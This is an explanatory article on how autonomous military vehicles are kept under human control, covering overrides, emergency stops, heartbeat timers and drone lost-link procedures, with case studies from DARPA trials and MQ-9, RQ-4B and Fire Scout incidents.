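# Human override and automatic stops in autonomous military vehicles

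## What counts as losing control of a military vehicle, and what are an override and an automatic stop?

An autonomous military vehicle is a ground vehicle, aircraft or boat that steers itself for at least part of a mission. Armed forces use them for scouting, mine clearing, bomb disposal and carrying supplies, and some carry weapons. *Testing of Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2008), a US Army procedure for test ranges, covers land vehicles ranging from robots that a soldier can throw to machines of 70 tons. Usually nobody is on board to step on the brake, so a person who wants to stop the vehicle has to reach it by radio or press a switch on its body. If neither is possible, the vehicle's own equipment has to deal with the problem.

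One safeguard is an override, a human command that takes precedence over the vehicle's software. The other is an automatic stop, which the vehicle starts by itself when it detects a fault, a lost link or a broken limit.

### How much of the driving the software does

In remote driving, a person steers from a distance and the vehicle carries out each command. The US Army distinguishes operators who watch the vehicle directly from those who rely on the video, sound and data it sends back, but driving takes the operator's full attention in both cases. The MAUL, a Ford F-250 pickup that Forterra converted for mine clearing, is a current vehicle that can be driven this way. According to Military Times, it has no one in the driver's seat and can either drive itself or be controlled by an operator.

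In supervised autonomy, the software drives while a person watches and can step in. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), the main US safety guidance for designers of such vehicles, defines this as a mode in which an operator can "intervene and terminate selected operations or activities". Because the definition covers only "selected" operations, a supervisor may be able to cancel a strike but have no practical say in how the vehicle gets around a tree. In October 2026, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, tested four off-road vehicles under this kind of supervision at Fort Knox, Kentucky.

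Autonomy without a continuous link means the vehicle continues its mission while out of contact. The nearest current example comes from RACER, the DARPA programme that also produced the Fort Knox vehicles. In November 2025, soldiers at Fort Irwin, California, assigned autonomous long-range reconnaissance to RACER Fleet Vehicles, which use the body of a Polaris off-road buggy, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*. Daigle (2026), in *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint*, reports that the software drives off road without satellite navigation or maps prepared beforehand. Digi24's *Pentagonul testează roboți de război care vânează ținte în grup, fără GPS* adds that DARPA also intends RACER for places where communications are disrupted, though this design aim is weaker evidence than a test with the radio off.

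These are modes of operation more than types of vehicle, and one truck may use all of them in an afternoon. The common label "semi-autonomous" is less useful because the Department of Defense uses it for a system that may make only certain decisions without a person, while the US Army uses it for a vehicle with several modes of control running at once, such as one that drives itself while an operator works the gun by remote control.

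### Ways of losing control

*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, gives a working definition of lost control as the point when accountable people can no longer prevent, interrupt or contain a system's consequential actions outside its authorised scope within the time the mission requires. The article is mostly about software agents, but the definition suits vehicles well because it requires no judgement about what the machine "intended" and it includes a deadline. If a stop command arrives after the collision, control has failed even if the vehicle then obeys it.

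By this test, a broken radio link is not yet a loss of control. If the vehicle halts within limits that people set before it left, they have still contained it. The Department of Defense likewise lists loss of communications separately from loss of command and control. In the middle case, where nobody knows what the vehicle is doing, Eurasia Review treats control as unverified and recommends reducing the system's permissions in proportion. The department's blunter rule is that operators should consider the vehicle unsafe until someone can verify that it is in a safe state.

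Control can fail when the link between operator and vehicle fails, software or hardware fails, an outsider interferes, or the operator sends a wrong command. Each cause affects a different part of the control process, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

When the link fails, for example because of a hill or a damaged antenna, the vehicle no longer receives valid signals from its operator. This state is called lost link. The operator cannot override the vehicle because no command reaches it, so the vehicle must already have a fallback action on board, which is whatever its designers programmed it to do when it cannot continue normally. For armed vehicles, the Department of Defense adds that during communications trouble the weapon should not engage any target that an operator had not selected beforehand, and that even those earlier approvals should expire after a time that suits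 the mission.

A vehicle's software or hardware can fail while its link to the operator still works. The operator sees the vehicle veer off and sends the stop command, but the computer that should carry it out has failed. A fallback action that runs on the same computer can fail for the same reason, so a separate path to the brakes helps. The US Army requires every ground vehicle under test to carry a redundant emergency stop with its own power supply, and the Department of Defense asks designers to keep safety-significant software separate from other software.

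An outsider can interfere with a vehicle by jamming, by spoofing, or by sending it commands. Jamming drowns out a radio or navigation signal so that the vehicle cannot receive it, while spoofing feeds the vehicle false signals that it accepts as genuine. If an intruder sends commands, a vehicle with no fault can obey the wrong person. To prevent this, the Department of Defense wants vehicles to carry out only valid commands from their authorised controller. This requirement conflicts with the remedies for the other failures, because an enemy could also trigger a stop that is easy for anyone to trigger. Jamming is especially difficult to handle because it may look to the receiver like an ordinary lost link. If the vehicle halts, as would be sensible when a hill blocks the signal, it may be doing exactly what the jammer wanted.

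When an operator sends a wrong command, the link is good, the sender is genuine and the vehicle does what it was told, so a system that watches only for faults and lost signals will not detect the mistake. Giving the operator more authority does not solve this problem, because the operator made the mistake. The Department of Defense instead addresses it through the design of the controls. It wants operators to check the vehicle's state before giving it a task, and to be able to cancel a command and receive confirmation that the cancellation worked. Its example of a kill switch requires two independent actions in a fixed order, so that an accidental bump cannot set it off. Two actions take more time in an emergency, so the department also asks for an interface quick enough for the operator to complete both before the accident happens.

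### The terms for stopping and taking over

An emergency stop is a dedicated function that stops a vehicle regardless of what its driving software commands. It can be triggered by a person or by the loss of a signal. When a lost signal triggers it, it is also an automatic stop. But many automatic stops don't use a dedicated function. For example, the driving software may brake when a sensor reading makes no sense.

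An override can be an order to stop, turn, slow down or abandon the mission. A handover passes control from software to a person, or back, and unlike an override, it requires somebody to take over the driving. Control can also pass between operators, and in any such transfer each side may think the other is in charge. The Department of Defense therefore wants one operator to keep active control throughout. It also wants operators to be able to take control and to abort the mission, but qualifies both with "appropriate and feasible".

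Suppose a supply truck meets a fallen tree. Its operator, watching from a distance, orders it to reverse, which is an override. She then takes over the steering to find a way round, which is a handover. Halfway round, the link drops and the truck brakes by itself. This is an automatic stop, and also the truck's fallback action. Before looking underneath, a mechanic uses the emergency stop by pressing the red button on the truck's side. An aircraft that lost its link could not have halted, so its fallback action might be to circle, return or land.

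"Switching off" a military vehicle can mean halting it, disarming its weapon or shutting down its computer. These are separate acts, and none of the terms in this section covers all three. A halted vehicle can still have a loaded gun and a turret that turns, and a disarmed vehicle can still run someone over. Shutting down the computer may neither halt the vehicle nor disarm it, depending on how the brakes and the firing circuit behave without the computer. The operator may also lose the camera picture and position report that would show whether the vehicle is safe to approach. Shutting down an aircraft's computer in flight may cause a crash.

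Ending an unmanned aircraft's flight does not necessarily make its weapons safe. In an example from the Department of Defense, an aircraft tries to release a weapon, but the release fails and the weapon stays on its rack. When the aircraft lands, the weapon is as dangerous as before, and the people at the landing site are now next to it. The department therefore asks for a design that lets the crew make the rack and the weapon safe on recovery and see that they have done so.

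### Divided authority at Fort Knox

The DARPA trial of 15 October 2026 shows how separately people and software can hold these powers. US European Command requested it, according to Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, to explore whether autonomous vehicles could go ahead of American troops and find enemy forces. (Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* attributes the request to European allies.)

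OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* gives the fullest description, relaying the Army's own account. The operator received a simulated warning based on satellite images and assigned the mission to a team of four vehicles. The operator only has to mark a grid over passable ground to set a route, and the vehicles find their way with their own sensors. One vehicle went ahead while three stayed back. Halfway up a hill, it detected a possible target and stopped to wait for orders. Two more moved up to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 275 metres away.

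Movement, detection and tracking were autonomous, but the operator had to approve any shot. The operator received a cropped image of each detection. Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, told the Army that the operator had full control over how to respond to what the robots saw. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that the robots "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger."

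The power to refuse permission to fire is real authority, but it covers only one function. If a vehicle had driven towards a bystander, refusing permission to fire would not have stopped it; someone would have had to override the driving or trigger an emergency stop. The approval also depends on the autonomous software, because the operator judges the images it sends and may never learn of an object it failed to detect. The lead vehicle's halt on the hill was a planned pause, not an automatic stop in the sense used here, although a soldier standing nearby might not have been able to tell the difference. The accounts mention no fault, lost link or broken limit.

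The trial is weak evidence of how well the arrangement works. OKDIARIO notes that no figures have been published for hits, errors or response times, and the trial was a demonstration watched by about two dozen military and government visitors. DARPA plans another test in December to collect soldiers' opinions.

Another recent case, besides Fort Knox, was the Project Sandhills exercise at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in August 2026. Military Times reported that the MAUL truck steered itself there while an automated turret on board destroyed attacking drones. A person may still have supervised the turret. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes a counter-drone turret at Project Sandhills 2.0 that needed human authorisation to act. A US directive on autonomy in weapons governs how much of the decision to act people may delegate, but it does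 not specify what the truck carrying the turret should do when something breaks.

### Why a halt is not always safe

When a self-driving civilian car develops a fault, it usually pulls over and parks. The same response will often work for the Army's most ordinary vehicles. According to El Cronista's *Robotaxis could be coming to US Army bases*, self-driving cars and vans arrived at Fort Benning, Georgia, in November 2026 for trials on approved routes that avoid the airfield and the ammunition supply points, with a safety driver in each vehicle during testing. If one of them develops a fault, it can stop at the kerb.

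Elsewhere, stopping may only replace one danger with another. A boat that loses power drifts, and other vessels may not expect it to be there. During one test, a US Navy drone boat stalled and another vessel struck it. A truck that brakes in the middle of a convoy is an obstacle to the driver behind. An armed vehicle may stop with its weapon still live. A scout vehicle that stops on an exposed slope is within the enemy's reach. When the lead vehicle did this at Fort Knox, two more vehicles had to come forward to cover it.

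A Department of Defense guide defines a safe state in two ways. Its glossary says a system in a safe state can do no harm to people or other entities. The body of the guide says a safe state poses an acceptable level of risk for the mode of operation and the environment. It gives the example of an armed weapon, which is unsafe during transport but safe to everyone except the enemy during an engagement. The glossary's definition is too strict for a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane or drifting across a shipping route. The second definition is more realistic, but it makes safety depend on where the vehicle is and what it is doing. Yet the department also wants a vehicle with a serious failure to move to a safe state that its designers configured in advance, when they could not know whether it would be in a depot, on a public road or in front of an enemy position.

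## How does a ground vehicle's emergency stop work?

For most ground vehicles, designers choose a standstill as the safe state, with the brakes on and the engine unable to turn the wheels. The stop begins when a person presses a button or the vehicle detects a fault. A radio or wire carries the signal to an onboard receiver. A safety controller, a small computer or circuit separate from the driving software, then cuts the throttle and applies the brakes. Public information about these parts comes mostly from purchasing documents, manufacturers' manuals and patents, which describe how engineers intend a design to work but not how well it performs.

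### From the button to the brakes

The US Army specified a complete stop system for a self-driving SUV in a purchasing notice, TACOM Contracting Center's *The requirement is for one (1) turnkey autonomous drive-by-wire SUV vehicle* (2011). The SUV was part of a plan for a small fleet that would help guards patrol a base. The notice required two stop buttons on the outside of the vehicle and a hand-held radio transmitter for people further away. The stop had to apply the main brake fully within one second, disable power to the drive train, and disconnect the drive-by-wire system, the electronics through which a computer steers, accelerates and brakes. Disabling the drive train's power prevents the engine from pushing against the brakes, and disconnecting the drive-by-wire system blocks commands that faulty software could still send during the stop.

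The notice also required the stop to work through hardware alone. Such a stop works even when a program has crashed, which may be the reason for pressing the button. A separate button in the cab, the emergency manual override, had to release the brake within a second, unless the person inside was pressing the brake, and disconnect the computer so that this person could drive. TACOM Contracting Center also asked for a milder automatic response, in which the navigation system would pause when it detected a failed sensor or a fault in the drive-by-wire system. Because that pause depends on the navigation system, it offers little protection when the navigation software has failed.

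The SUV had to drive at up to 25 mph, or about 11 metres per second, so it could travel up to 11 metres before the brakes were fully on, even if the stop met this specification.

FORT Robotics' *Vehicle Safety Controller Hardware Manual* (2021) describes the step between the radio and the brakes in more detail. Two controllers inside the receiver test themselves and each other. The receiver's output is a pair of relays, which are switches that stay closed only while current flows through their coils. The relays open if someone presses the stop button on the remote control or a wired button on the vehicle, if the vehicle's software signals a stop, or if the radio link drops.

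A vehicle builder can use the relays to cut power to the motors. The receiver's role ends at the relays, and FORT Robotics warns designers to make sure that opening them prevents motion. If a builder connects them to the wrong circuit, the receiver can work as intended while the truck keeps moving.

### Why power holds the brakes off

A stop that needs no software may still need electricity. If an electric motor has to press the brake, a flat battery or a severed cable leaves the vehicle rolling. Designers avoid this by using springs to push the brake on and electric power to hold it off. Mobility Engineering's *Fail-Safe Electromagnetic Motor Brakes* (2002), an article on brakes for robot arms, defines a "fail-safe" brake as one that releases when the power comes on and engages when the power goes off. In a typical design, current through a coil creates a magnetic field that pulls a metal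 plate back against the springs and frees the wheel. When the current stops, the springs push the plate back into place.

Bullick (2021), writing for the brake maker KEB about forklifts and driverless warehouse vehicles, explains that a vehicle that loses power usually loses control too, so the safe response is to stop as quickly as possible. This suits a slow machine on a flat floor better than a truck descending a gravel track, where suddenly braking at full force may start a skid.

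The arrangement has other drawbacks. The brake draws power while the vehicle moves, and Mobility Engineering described the commercial brakes of its day as large and complex, and said they used a lot of power and ran hot. A vehicle with a dead battery also cannot roll, so a crew cannot easily tow it out of the way. One patent, *Failsafe parking brake manual override*, addresses this with an external lever that slackens the spring. But if the crew forgets to reset the lever, the brake will not come on at the next power failure.

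### Heartbeats and the watchdog timer

If the vehicle stopped only on receiving a stop message, it would keep driving after the transmitter broke or a hill blocked the signal. The transmitter therefore sends a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals which shows that the link and the sender are working. Each heartbeat resets a watchdog timer on the vehicle. If an expected heartbeat doesn't arrive, the timer runs out and triggers a fallback action, which has the same effect as pressing the stop button.

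An explicit stop message is still useful because it saves time. With a timeout of half a second, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 5 metres before the timer runs out. Over a good short-range data link, a stop message can arrive in about a hundredth of a second, during which the vehicle moves 10 centimetres. If the message is lost, the timer still stops the vehicle, provided that pressing the button also ends the normal heartbeats. *System and method for remote control of unmanned vehicles*, another patent, combines the two methods, with one failsafe that halts the machinery when the connection breaks and another that determines whether to halt from the signal it receives.

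Delayed heartbeats can keep a vehicle moving when it should stop. Suppose the operator's transmitter fails while a radio relay still holds two seconds of its messages. As the relay sent them on, each old heartbeat would reset the timer, and the vehicle would drive for two more seconds with nobody able to stop it.

Sequence numbers prevent this. The vehicle sends a numbered message, the operator's unit returns the number, and the vehicle compares it with the latest number it has sent. At ten messages a second, if the vehicle has reached 520 and a reply carries the number 500, the reply is two seconds out of date and the vehicle ignores it. The exchange has to run in both directions because a simple counter on the operator's heartbeats would expose repeated or shuffled messages, but not a queue of late ones that arrived in order. Numbering does not prove who sent a message, so it does not stop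 an enemy from forging one.

The driving computer can also fail, and the receiver can monitor it in the same way. In FORT Robotics' system, the computer sends the receiver a heartbeat 20 times a second. If the heartbeats stop for 500 milliseconds, the receiver signals an emergency stop. This function is off by default, and the company does not count it as safety-rated because it relies on application software. A steady heartbeat also doesn't show that the whole computer is working, since one program may keep sending heartbeats after the steering program has frozen.

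After a stop, the receiver's relays stay open until someone has acknowledged and corrected the problem. A specification on the tender site BidNet Direct for converting a vehicle to drive-by-wire also requires at least three actions to switch on autonomous mode, such as pressing the brake and then pressing and releasing a button. Precautions like these keep a vehicle from lurching forward when its link returns, but a brief loss of signal can then leave it stopped until someone intervenes.

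### An illustration: three missed heartbeats or five

The designer of a watchdog timer has to choose how many missed heartbeats to allow before the vehicle stops. A lower limit stops the vehicle sooner when the link really fails, but it also causes more spurious stops, which are automatic stops when nothing dangerous was happening.

Heartbeats come 10 times a second, and each one has an independent probability *p* = 0.1 of getting lost. Let *E*(*k*) be the average number of heartbeats until *k* in a row go missing. A run of *k* misses needs a run of *k* − 1 misses first, which takes *E*(*k* − 1) heartbeats on average, and then one more heartbeat. With probability *p*, that heartbeat also goes missing and completes the run. Otherwise the count returns to zero and everything starts again. This gives

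*E*(*k*) = *E*(*k* − 1) + 1 + (1 − *p*) × *E*(*k*), so *E*(*k*) = (*E*(*k* − 1) + 1) / *p*.

With *E*(0) = 0, the values for one to five misses are 10, 110, 1,110, 11,110 and 111,110 heartbeats. Dividing by ten converts them to seconds.

After a real link failure, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second covers 3 metres while the timer waits for three misses. It covers another 2 metres during a 0.2-second actuation delay before the brakes take hold. Braking to a stop at 5 metres per second squared then takes 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres.

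| Misses allowed before stopping | Average time between spurious stops | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111 seconds | 15 metres |
| 4 | 18.5 minutes | 16 metres |
| 5 | 3.1 hours | 17 metres |

On these figures, waiting for five misses is clearly the better choice, because it makes spurious stops 100 times rarer and adds only 2 metres of travel. Slow brakes would matter more than the longer wait, since a brake that took a full second to act, as the Army's 2011 notice allowed, could add 8 metres.

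Real losses, however, come in bursts. A building that blocks one heartbeat will usually block the next few as well, which makes spurious stops more frequent than in this model. In an extreme case with the same 10 per cent loss rate, the link fails for one full second in every ten. The vehicle then stops once every ten seconds, whether its designers allow three misses or five. To avoid these stops, the timer would have to wait more than a second, and the vehicle would travel over 10 metres before it began to brake. To set the timer, designers therefore need to know how long the gaps last where the vehicle will drive, as well as the average loss rate.

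### Two paths for the stop signal

A stop signal has to reach the actuators, the devices that move the brakes, throttle and steering. *System and Method for Processing Safety Signals in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Barrett, Allard and colleagues, 2009), a patent from the robot maker iRobot, describes sending it by two paths. One is a data network such as CAN, a widely used standard for connecting a vehicle's electronic parts. The other is a current loop, a wire that carries current from one actuator to the next in a ring.

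The network can carry detailed instructions. In an example from the patent, a sensor indicates that a tractor has reached the end of its field, and the controller shuts off the tilling equipment while the tractor keeps running. The network can also spread a warning from a sensor that detects that the vehicle is about to overturn. But the controller has to be working to send these messages, and if the network fails, an actuator may keep doing what it was doing.

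The current loop works without sending a message. When a person presses the stop button or the brake pedal, the loop opens, the current stops, and the actuators detect the change. A severed wire also opens the loop, so it stops the vehicle instead of disabling the emergency stop. However, a loose connector can strand a vehicle that is otherwise working. A short circuit could still defeat the loop by letting current flow past an open switch, in which case the network provides a second way to stop the vehicle.

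FORT Robotics applies the same principle to wired stop buttons. Its receiver has two loops, and if a builder leaves either one unconnected, the receiver treats this as a fault and opens the relays.

A second path helps only if it doesn't share the part that fails. If both paths use the same brake actuator and it jams, or the same power supply and it fails, the vehicle may not stop. A separate power supply for the emergency stop protects against the power failure but not the jammed actuator.

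### A current military safety controller

A vehicle's driving software changes often, though its wiring can stay the same for years. *Ensuring Safe Control of Automated/Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (Underhill, Delecki and Sullivan, 2025), a paper published by the engineering society SAE, presents a way to keep military and civilian off-road vehicles safe while developers quickly change their hardware and software. These vehicles are complex, use a lot of open-source software and often work around people.

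Moog's *Ensuring Safe Control of Automated and Autonomous Ground Vehicles* describes the Moog Safe Motion Controller, which monitors a vehicle independently of its autonomy software and can limit or halt its movement. It has a two-channel safety computer, a board that connects the sensors and stop buttons, and another that keeps the power supply steady. People can trigger an emergency stop by wire or radio, for one vehicle or a whole fleet. The controller also uses satellite positioning and motion sensors to keep the vehicle out of restricted areas, and radar to detect nearby people and obstacles. Depending on the vehicle, the controller intervenes through the electrical or hydraulic system.

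The radar works only within a few metres. With the braking figures from the illustration, a vehicle that detects a person 3 metres ahead can stop in time only if it is moving at about 4.6 metres per second (16 km/h) or less. The radar is therefore useful when soldiers walk among slow vehicles, but not when a vehicle drives fast across country. Enforcing the boundaries of restricted areas depends partly on satellite positioning, which jamming can block.

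Moog rates the system as comparable to SIL 2 or PL d, grades from international safety standards, and says that a single fault would not compromise the safety function. These claims describe the system's design, not its record of stops in the field. Moog also says that the controller protects people in training "without sacrificing full combat capability", which suggests that the limits on movement could differ in combat. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Safety for UGVs* describes a similar independent monitor whose rules can vary with the mission and how close people are.

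### Cutting power at once or braking under control

A safety controller can cut power and apply full brakes immediately, or it can bring the vehicle to a controlled stop before cutting power. An immediate cut depends on the fewest working parts, so it is the better choice when the software or sensors may be at fault, but it can leave the vehicle without steering control. The emergency stop on the Army's 2011 SUV had to disconnect the computer, so if the cab had been empty, the vehicle would have braked with nothing steering it.

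Utah State University's technology summary *Intelligent Urgent Stop for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) says that many autonomous vehicles respond to an urgent stop by braking hard and skidding to a halt. It describes this as usually fine on a predictable surface such as an asphalt motorway, but not for a much larger vehicle on uneven ground with inconsistent grip. A locked wheel cannot steer, and a top-heavy vehicle that slides sideways into a rut may roll over. Braking distance also grows on slippery ground. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop if it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, but 25 metres if the surface allows only 2.

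Some military vehicles tip over easily, so their emergency stop systems have to account for rollover. HigherGov's *Squad Multipurpose Equipment Transporter (SMET) Tele-Operation Feedback System*, which reproduces an Army research topic, describes a two-month exercise in which an infantry company and a combat engineer squad tried nearly a dozen different equipment-carrying vehicles, all of which had problems with rollovers. This does not show that emergency braking caused the rollovers.

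In 2018, the Army set a research requirement for an urgent stop that could "avoid uncontrolled skidding or rollover", according to the text quoted in *The Army Wants to Teach Self-Driving Tanks to Hit Their Brakes* (The National Interest, 2018). The Army wanted the system to stop a vehicle abruptly on any terrain and during any manoeuvre. Engineers would program in how each type of vehicle moves, and the system would allow for ground conditions that affect slip and braking force. Developers would be able to set speed limits or geographic boundaries that trigger a stop. Losing the connection to a remote control also had to trigger one, and the system had to work without GPS. The requirement described research goals and did not show that any vehicle could meet them.

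Autonomous Solutions, Inc. (ASI), which makes kits for automating vehicles, proposed a controller of this kind that would use both steering and brakes. It would combine a model of the vehicle with information about the terrain and estimates of surface friction. ASI had been working with the Army on describing terrain since 2014, according to iVT International. The controller has to identify the surface before an emergency begins, because the Utah State University method, developed with ASI, takes up to a few seconds to do so, and a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second covers 20 metres in two seconds. ASI therefore intends its system to monitor the ground continuously and keep updating its model.

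*Intelligent Urgent Stop System for an Autonomous Vehicle* (2022), a patent application, describes a controller that uses its own sensor to map a path around obstacles to a standstill. When something triggers a stop, the vehicle steers and brakes along this path. In one version, the urgent-stop controller commands the steering and brakes directly. In another, it sends an instruction to the normal driving controller, which would not work if that controller had crashed.

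Even the direct version needs working sensors, steering and electric power, and a failure in one of these may have caused the emergency. Designers can guard against this by giving the controlled stop a time limit, after which the hardware cuts power and applies the brakes. In the illustration, braking from 10 metres per second takes two seconds, so the limit might be three seconds. If the controlled stop did nothing at all, the vehicle would then travel 42 metres before coming to rest, compared with 12 metres after an immediate cut. A better safeguard is to check after half a second whether the vehicle is slowing down and cut the power if it is not, which would reduce the total to 17 metres.

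The operator can also have a choice of responses. *Development of a Multi-Level Emergency Stop System for Unmanned Vehicles*, a Virginia Tech thesis, presents a hand-held transmitter with three switches, each of which triggers a response that the user defines. The remote control for the Army's 2011 SUV had to offer both a pause and a stop. In the receiver from FORT Robotics, a pause leaves the relays closed and sets the joystick commands to zero, so the vehicle halts only if its drive system responds to those commands. If it does not, the operator can still press the emergency stop, but the vehicle will keep moving until then.

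## What does an aircraft or boat do when its control link fails?

A ground vehicle can usually brake and stay where it is, but stopping means something different for each type of aircraft or boat. A fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving to stay in the air, while a helicopter can hover until its fuel runs out. A boat without propulsion drifts with the wind and current, and an underwater vehicle whose motor stops may rise, sink or drift. Designers therefore give these vehicles a sequence of fallback actions. The early actions give the operator time to restore the link, and the later ones take the vehicle to a place where it can end its journey with the least harm.

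### Uplink and downlink

The uplink carries commands to the vehicle, and the downlink carries back its position, condition and camera pictures. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages civil airspace in the United States, treated the loss of either one as a lost link in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice to air traffic controllers. The notice expired in 2017, when the FAA moved its contents into a standing order.

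The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, starts its lost-link route only when the uplink fails, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation, MQ-9A, T/N 12-4175*. If only the downlink fails, the aircraft keeps carrying out commands from a crew that cannot see the results. The emergency procedure is therefore to switch off the uplink, which makes the aircraft start the lost-link route.

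The crash of an MQ-1B Predator, an older drone, shows the danger of leaving the uplink on. The crew lost contact and switched to another control position. This restored the uplink, but the downlink failed about five seconds later. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the aircraft was receiving commands from a console with the throttle at idle, while the crew believed that both links were down and that it was flying its emergency route. The autopilot was also holding a set airspeed. Without engine power, it could do this only by descending, and the aircraft flew into the ground.

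### The usual sequence in the air

A drone that loses its link usually waits first, holding its course or circling. According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), brief losses of contact are routine and operators almost always restore control soon afterwards. Waiting avoids abandoning a mission over a short interruption, but it is safe only if the nearby airspace is clear. At 60 metres per second, a drone that holds its course for 30 seconds travels 1.8 kilometres with nobody steering it.

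The drone may then climb, because hills and the curve of the Earth block direct radio signals. Over flat ground, the distance to the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres. This gives about 100 kilometres at 2,000 feet and 250 kilometres at 12,500 feet. However, climbing uses fuel and may take the drone through heights where other aircraft are flying. It also does little for a satellite link, which hills and the horizon seldom block in flight.

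Circling gives the operator more time, but the drone has to leave while it still has enough fuel to get home. Suppose it has fuel for five hours, its base is 600 kilometres away, and it flies at 200 kilometres per hour. The return takes three hours, so with a half-hour reserve it can circle for an hour and a half. A headwind of 40 kilometres per hour lengthens the return to three hours and 45 minutes and halves the time for circling. A timer that the crew set before take-off could therefore keep the drone circling too long if the headwind is stronger than forecast.

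If the link does not return, the drone flies a preplanned route. The FAA wants each lost-link procedure to list the route, the points for circling, the altitudes, and places to end the flight if the drone cannot get back. The drone has to know its position to follow the route. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, it may have to rely on motion sensors, whose errors grow with time. Air traffic controllers and the pilots of other aircraft need to be able to predict the drone's path. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that this predictability was an aim of DO-400, a guidance document on lost-link procedures that covers every phase of flight from taxiing to the end of the landing run.

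At the end of the route, the drone may land by itself, or a crew at the airfield may take over by direct radio. If it cannot reach a runway, its crew may ditch it in the sea. In September 2023, the crew of an MQ-9 with a failed generator chose to ditch it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*, they left it circling over water near a US vessel and did not set a return route before the battery that powered the satellite link ran out. The aircraft circled for more than two hours, until it ran out of fuel. Investigators found that the crew could have saved it by setting a return route at any time before the link failed.

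### A route that was out of date

A preplanned route can become dangerous if nobody updates it. On 6 May 2017, an MQ-9 was returning from a mission in US Central Command's region, which includes the Middle East. The mission crew, who controlled it by satellite, handed it over to a crew at the airfield, who used direct radio. The airfield crew had their own emergency route ready, but the US Air Force investigation found that their attempt to send it to the aircraft failed. The pilot later changed the route on his screen without sending the new version.

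The aircraft therefore still had the mission crew's route on board. On the way home, that crew had moved the route's starting point forward several times without deleting the waypoints already behind the aircraft, which was common practice. As a result, the stored route led far back into the mission area before turning for the airfield.

About 22 minutes after the handover, the aircraft was only three or four nautical miles from the ground antennas when another MQ-9, transmitting at high power on the ground, drowned out the downlink. The aircraft's crew followed procedure and switched off the uplink, and the aircraft climbed past 12,500 feet and flew away from the airfield. The old route's instructions kept its direct-radio transmitters off, so the airfield crew could not restore the downlink. The mission crew could not regain control by satellite either, because the airfield crew had already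 shut down the satellite modem to get ahead on their checklist. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed.

General Atomics, the manufacturer, found no malfunction in the aircraft's systems. The only confirmation that the crew had sent a route was a brief message on the pilot's lower display. A computer check comparing the fuel on board with the length of the stored route could have warned the crew while they still had control.

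### Losing the link during a landing

An aircraft that loses its control link while moving fast on a runway may be safer taking off again than trying to stop without a pilot. The MQ-9 has a special response for this situation, in which it applies full engine power and climbs away from people and buildings. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-9A, T/N 14-4267* describes what happened when an MQ-9 did this at Kanoya Air Base in Japan on 22 August 2023.

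The uplink failed three seconds after the aircraft touched down. The aircraft accelerated and lifted off nine seconds later, as its designers intended. Six seconds after that, the uplink returned and restored control from the ground. The pilot's throttle lever was still at idle from the landing, so engine power dropped. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings lost lift, and hit the runway 15 seconds after the link returned. The crew should have moved the throttle forward to match the automatic setting or switched off the ground transmitter. A design that kept the automatic setting until the pilot deliberately accepted control would have removed this danger.

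A partly working connection can also disrupt an automatic landing. In August 2021, the controls of an RQ-4B, a high-altitude surveillance drone, locked up during a flight near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the aircraft began an automatic return. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released*, the pilot did not disconnect the ground station in time, so the aircraft did not descend as planned and began another approach. A second crew then connected to it but did not know how its software handled a repeated approach. The aircraft overshot the base and crashed in a field 6.8 miles from the runway. The investigators blamed the second crew's wrong commands and inadequate supervision, and listed the lockup and the late disconnection as contributing factors.

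### The Fire Scout flight of August 2010

Sometimes the fallback action does not start. When a Predator lost its satellite link over Turkey in August 2017, it never attempted its emergency route, according to Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019). The best-known American example is the 2 August 2010 flight of an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a Navy helicopter drone.

The Navy was testing an unmanned Fire Scout helicopter at Patuxent River, Maryland. FlightGlobal's *Fire Scout restrictions after lost link* (2010) reported that operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. According to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, a Navy spokesman said a program should have made the helicopter return to the airfield immediately and land. Instead, it flew north-northwest at about 2,000 feet and crossed the outer ring of the restricted airspace around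 Washington. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* mentions no reported conflicts with crewed aircraft.

Navy Captain Tim Dunigan gave the distance as 23 miles, according to an Aviation Week report relayed by The Register, which matches the 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres) in FlightGlobal's report. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* cites a Navy spokesman who said the helicopter was back at the field about 20 minutes after contact failed, but Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010) says it flew unguided for more than half an hour. Flying 23 miles out and 23 miles back in 20 minutes would require an average speed of 138 miles per hour, so the 20 minutes may refer to the outward flight alone. Both accounts put the helicopter about 40 miles from Washington, so it entered only the outer part of the restricted airspace.

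The Navy blamed a software anomaly that let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedures, and Rear Admiral William Shannon called it a "software logic flaw". The Register adds that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, causing it to fly on instead. If so, the command cancelled the routine without giving the operators control.

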